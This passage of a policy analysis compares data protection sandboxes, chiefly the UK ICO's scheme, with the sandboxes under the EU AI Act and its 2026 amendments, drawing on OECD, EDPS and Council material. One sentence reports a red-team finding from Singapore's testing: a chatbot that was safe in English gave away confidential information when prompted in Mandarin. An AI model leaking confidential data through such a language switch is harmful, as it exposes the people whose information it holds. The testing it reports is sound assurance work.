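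The benefits the OECD lists come mainly from finance. It reports that 40 per cent of the firms that completed the FCA's first round later received funding, and that the FCA's sandbox brought firms to market 40 per cent faster than its standard authorisation process. The first figure may partly reflect the FCA's skill in choosing promising firms. The second has no real equivalent in data protection, because a company does not normally need a licence from the ICO or the CNIL before launching a product. Regulators also learn from participants and issue better guidance, as the ICO did after its work with Yoti, and this benefit carries over more easily to data protection.

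### Objections and replies

The OECD cites a business group's estimate that a sandbox costs a regulator about $1 million to run. Norway's grant for 2021 was similar, at about $1.1 million. The OECD also cites a 2019 report in which a quarter of regulators had launched sandboxes without first studying demand, feasibility or likely effects. Some had not expected applications and test plans to take so much work. The OECD recommends assessing these things before launch. A regulator might also find that ordinary guidance would answer the same questions for less money.

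A sandbox helps a few companies and leaves out their competitors. The OECD gives the example of the ICO's test phase, which admitted ten of 63 applicants (the ICO counts 65 applications). In Taiwan, according to the OECD, the financial regulator rejects later applicants with similar business models because they are no longer innovative, which could give the companies admitted early a lasting advantage. Citing EU case law, the OECD says an experiment may treat companies differently if it is temporary and uses objective criteria. It also suggests involving competition experts.

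The objection is weaker against a sandbox that grants no exemptions, because participants gain no legal permission that their competitors lack. They do gain free expert advice and perhaps credibility with investors and partners. Regulators share some of the advice by publishing it, but slowly. The CNIL published its recommendations from the 2021 health round in July 2023. Norway's evaluators found that such material mostly reached people who already followed the subject.

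Critics of sandboxes worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. The OECD warns of a related risk, that countries competing for investment might lower their safeguards and companies might seek out the most lenient sandbox. It recommends common entry criteria and international cooperation, and suggests that trade agreements could one day help countries recognise each other's sandbox results. Mutual recognition would make sense for formal product tests, but it is harder to see how it would work for informal advice that does not bind even the regulator that gave it.

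Published advice offers some protection against regulatory capture, because outsiders can see whether the regulator was too generous. The CNIL's advice to RATP, for example, rejected the idea that made the project attractive. However, outsiders can't check what the regulator chooses not to publish.

The OECD notes that regulators have no standard way to decide whether a product is innovative and often rely on desk research. Staff who do not understand an AI system might reject a good project or draw the wrong conclusions from a test. The OECD recommends more technical training, cooperation between regulators, and clearer criteria for both admission and testing. Participants in Norway's sandbox had also asked for more technical expertise.

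The OECD suggests that companies might be reluctant to take part if they have to reveal their algorithms and trade secrets without a legal waiver. Experience in data protection mostly contradicts this. The ICO, Datatilsynet and the CNIL all had several times more applicants than places in their first rounds, although none offered an exemption. Interest may still fade in later rounds, as it did in Norway.

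### Later OECD work

The OECD returned to the subject in *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, an article on a webinar it held in November 2025 with officials and experts from seven countries. It now accepts that there is no universal definition of a sandbox. It describes sandboxes run by regulators, "operational" ones that provide data and computing facilities for testing, and hybrids of the two. It also reports that the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank, had identified more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology by February 2025. *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), the think tank's study of AI sandboxes, includes those that were only announced or in development as well as completed ones, so a count of this kind does not show how many were operating.

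Of the non-European schemes in the article, Brazil's sandbox for AI and data protection is the closest to the ICO's in subject. It is meant to help companies comply and to show regulators where the rules may need adjusting. A partner university trains participants before they begin experiments, and an evaluation follows. Brazil consulted internationally on its method, but the OECD does not name the ICO as a source. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, by contrast, specialist testers examine generative AI applications for faults such as data leaks. In an earlier pilot, a chatbot that safely handled questions in English gave away confidential information when a tester wrote in Mandarin.

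The article repeats the 2023 paper's concerns about expertise and coordination, and adds that some regulators need money as well as advice. Israel has a fund that supports regulators that launch AI sandboxes and gives grants to participating companies. Korea's experience suggests that strict safety conditions can discourage small companies, and that it is hard to turn sandbox results into better rules even after many experiments.

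The OECD also acknowledges that the effects of sandboxes are still hard to measure. It proposes tracking how quickly compliant products reach the market, whether the rules become clearer, and whether laws or standards change as a result. These measures would be more informative than the satisfaction surveys on which the ICO has largely relied, but they too would need a comparison group.

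## The EU AI Act's sandboxes compared with the ICO design

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, requires every member state to have an AI sandbox operating by 2 August 2027. Because these sandboxes are set up by legislation, they can offer participants limited permission to reuse personal data and legal protection from some fines, which the ICO's scheme does not.

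### How sandboxes entered the Act

In November 2020 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its *Council Conclusions on Regulatory sandboxes and experimentation clauses* (2020). The Council encouraged the European Commission to consider experimentation clauses, provisions that let an authority apply a law flexibly to a particular test. It noted that sandboxes often involved AI and were used in sectors such as finance, health and energy. The conclusions did not mention the ICO or data protection sandboxes.

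The Commission included AI sandboxes in its proposal for the Act in April 2021. Two months later one of its officials, Yordanka Ivanova, said in a presentation, *Regulatory sandboxes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that the success of existing sandboxes in fields such as finance, data protection and energy had inspired the proposal. She did not name the ICO, but she probably had its scheme in mind, because most of its first projects had finished by then, whereas the Norwegian and French schemes were still in their first year.

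That July the ICO offered to share its experience with the Commission, in *The Information Commissioner’s response to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). The offer came too late to influence the original proposal, and it is not evidence that the Commission accepted. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a later briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin notes that the UK and Norway already had sandboxes for AI products, again without naming the ICO. These documents suggest that data protection sandboxes had some influence on the Act, but none credits the ICO with a particular feature.

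The Commission's original approach to fines was closer to the ICO's than the final law's is. Ivanova explained that authorities would have to consider a participant's conduct when deciding whether to impose a fine under data protection law. The ICO makes a similar promise about companies that have completed a project. The law adopted in 2024 goes further and rules out certain fines.

### What Articles 57 to 59 provide

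The European Parliament and the Council revised the sandbox rules in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They postponed the deadline for member states to set up national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Member states may set one up jointly with others. The Commission's AI Office may open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, may open one for those institutions.

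Under Article 57, a company can develop, train and test an innovative AI system in the sandbox for a limited time before putting it on the market. The company and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which may include real-world tests with safeguards agreed for each one. If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must reduce it. If the company cannot, the authority may suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently. Companies can also run real-world tests outside a sandbox under separate rules, which the 2026 amendments extended to AI in products such as medical devices.

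At the end, the authority provides an exit report on the project's activities, results and lessons. The company can use the report in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system (one subject to the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban) complies with the Act. Authorities and certification bodies must take the report "positively into account" to speed up the assessment, but they do not have to approve the system. For many high-risk systems, the company carries out the assessment itself, so the report is mainly useful as supporting evidence if an authority later investigates.

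A company that keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the AI Act. The same protection applies to other laws, including the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. Authorities keep their other powers, and the company remains liable for any damage its experiment causes to others.

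The protection from GDPR fines may matter more in practice. Most of the AI Act does not apply to a system in development unless the company tests it in real-world conditions, whereas the GDPR applies as soon as the company trains a model on personal data.

Article 59 lets participants develop, train and test certain AI systems with personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five fields: public safety and health, the environment, energy sustainability, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services. Several other conditions apply:

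- The company must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data must not be enough.
- It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it.
- It must watch for high risks to people's rights and be able to stop the processing.
- The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data it uses.
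- The company must delete the data when its participation ends or the storage period expires.

Article 59 could help public bodies that, like NAV, have records from past cases but no clear legal basis for training a model on them. It does not override national or EU laws that forbid reusing particular data.

The 2026 amendments also added Article 4a, which lets organisations use sensitive data, such as health information, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias and other data would not be enough. NAV and France Travail both struggled to reconcile checks for bias with data protection law. Because Article 4a also applies outside sandboxes, organisations in the EU with the same problem may now be able to solve it without one.

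### The two designs side by side

Article 58, *Detailed Arrangements For, and Functioning Of, AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, adds rules on entry and cost. The Commission's draft of the detailed rules would have let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025).

| Feature | ICO sandbox | AI Act sandboxes |
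|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No specific legislation | Articles 57 to 59 and a Commission implementing act |
| Operator | The ICO | National authorities, alone or jointly; the AI Office and the EDPS may run their own |
| Laws covered | UK data protection law | The AI Act, and other laws where the responsible authorities take part |
| Entry | Innovative use of personal data, public benefit, a legal grey area and a current area of focus | Open to any AI provider that meets transparent and fair criteria; decision within three months |
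| Cost | Free | Free for small and medium-sized companies, apart from exceptional costs |
| Data permission | None beyond ordinary law | Reuse of existing personal data for some public-interest systems |
| Enforcement relief | Comfort from enforcement, a conditional assurance about inadvertent breaches | No fines under the AI Act for participants who follow the plan, terms and guidance; no fines under other laws if the responsible authority took part |
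| Legal value of the result | A qualified statement that does not bind the courts | An exit report that authorities must take into account, without a guarantee of approval |

Both designs use a sandbox plan, a time limit and an exit report, but these features are too common to show borrowing.

### One system in both schemes

Suppose a small company is building software to help local authorities decide who qualifies for disability support. It wants to train the software on old case files, which contain health information. Under the AI Act, software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits counts as high-risk.

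In the UK, if the ICO accepted the project, its staff would advise the company on whether it had a legal ground for using the files and how to limit the data it used. If the law did not allow this use, the company would have to find other data or drop the project. It could run a pilot on real applicants only if the pilot would also be lawful outside the sandbox. If the company broke the law inadvertently while following the ICO's advice, the ICO would be unlikely to take action. At the end, the ICO might state that the software appeared to comply with UK data protection law.

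In an EU country, the company would apply to the national AI sandbox and receive a decision within three months. The data protection authority would have to take part because the software uses personal data. The company could train the software on the old files under Article 59 if it met all the conditions, including showing that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. But Article 59 would not cover a pilot in which the software influenced decisions about the people in those files, which would need an ordinary legal basis, as in the UK.

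If the company followed its plan and the authorities' guidance, it would be protected from fines under the AI Act and the GDPR. An applicant who wrongly lost support because of the software could still seek compensation. On leaving the sandbox, the company would have to delete the files and carry out its own conformity assessment, using the exit report as evidence. To retrain the software on similar files later, it would need another legal basis.

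The company might also have little time, because the requirements for this type of high-risk system apply from 2 December 2027. If its country opened a sandbox only at the August deadline, the company might not hear until November whether it had a place.

### Data protection authorities and the implementing act

Each member state chooses which authority runs its sandbox. Where a system uses personal data, that authority must involve the data protection authority in running the sandbox and supervising the use of the data. Norway plans to have Datatilsynet join projects in a sandbox that another agency runs. Participants' protection from GDPR fines depends on the data protection authority's involvement, so they could be left without it if that authority has too few staff to supervise a project and give guidance.

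The Act leaves many details to an implementing act, which the European Commission published in draft in December 2025. The EDPS responded in March 2026 with its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*. The EDPS pointed out that Article 59 covers only certain public-interest systems and asked the Commission to state explicitly that all other projects still need a valid legal basis for using personal data. It also wanted each sandbox plan to specify the types of personal data involved, how the participant would use the data, and the safeguards.

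The EDPS also questioned how authorities would choose projects. The draft told them to consider a project's economic viability, a criterion that does not appear in the Act. The EDPS thought authorities might be unable to judge this. It suggested that some sandboxes should focus on one technology rather than one sector, because problems such as language models generating false information occur in many sectors. It also called for authorities to consult each other about risks to fundamental rights, since these can lead to a suspension.

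According to Europalov's entry on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, the Commission adopted the final act on 10 November 2026. By then, the Digital Omnibus had required the act to also cover sandbox governance and the role of data protection authorities, so the final rules may differ from the draft on the points that most concerned the EDPS.

Under the Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the participant and the authority agree, whereas the ICO routinely publishes its reports. Authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, but these may not give other companies the detail they need. A 2026 policy note by CybeRights argues that sandboxes will deliver their promised benefits only if authorities deliberately design them for learning. Keeping exit reports confidential would make that learning harder.

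### Spain and the other member states

Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 and began working with 12 high-risk AI systems, according to Marcelin. The Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, drew on this experience to write guidelines on complying with the Act and published them in December 2025. Companies outside the sandbox can use them too. The guidelines do not show whether the 12 systems became safer or reached the market sooner.

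Marcelin also cites an academic count from August 2025, in which Spain was the only member state with an operating AI sandbox. Five others were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. The figures total 26, one short of the EU's 27 members. The count evidently left out schemes based on the GDPR, such as the one Denmark opened in 2024.

More sandboxes may have opened in the 16 months since the count. However, when the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026, one reason they gave was delays in setting up national authorities, so many governments were probably still behind schedule.

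### Common rules and lenient sandboxes

Marcelin warns that some authorities may have more resources than others, and that companies might choose the least demanding sandbox. The OECD has raised a similar concern about countries competing for investment. Article 58 addresses part of the problem by requiring fair and transparent entry criteria and similar procedures across the EU.

Article 58 requires every member state to give participation in another country's sandbox the same legal effects as participation in its own. This spares companies from repeating the process in each country, but a lenient authority's exit report could then help a company throughout the EU. The article also requires the Commission to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible in running their sandboxes, which limits how far common rules can make them equally strict.

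A lenient sandbox still could not waive the requirements for high-risk systems, and authorities elsewhere could act against an unsafe product once it was on the market. Poor advice may be a more serious risk than leniency. An authority that follows common procedures but lacks qualified staff could still give a company the wrong guidance. If the company followed that guidance in good faith, it could be safe from fines even though its system broke the law.

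### The Council's 2026 recommendation

On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that member states had agreed on a recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that participants may receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Under the recommendation, governments should set clear conditions on matters such as eligibility, liability and confidential information, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also encourages cross-border sandboxes and joint guidance on how to evaluate results.

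In September, the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes, meant for areas that EU legislation on sandboxes did not yet cover (Commission press release, reproduced in Europalov, *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser*, 2026). The AI Act's sandboxes already have binding rules. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) argues that the proposal was more ambitious than it looked and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

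The recommendation is not binding and does not let governments suspend EU law. A country could use it as a guide when granting exemptions from its own rules, but not from the GDPR. Data protection authorities in the EU would need new EU legislation to grant exemptions from the GDPR, just as the ICO found in July 2026 that it would need an Act of Parliament.
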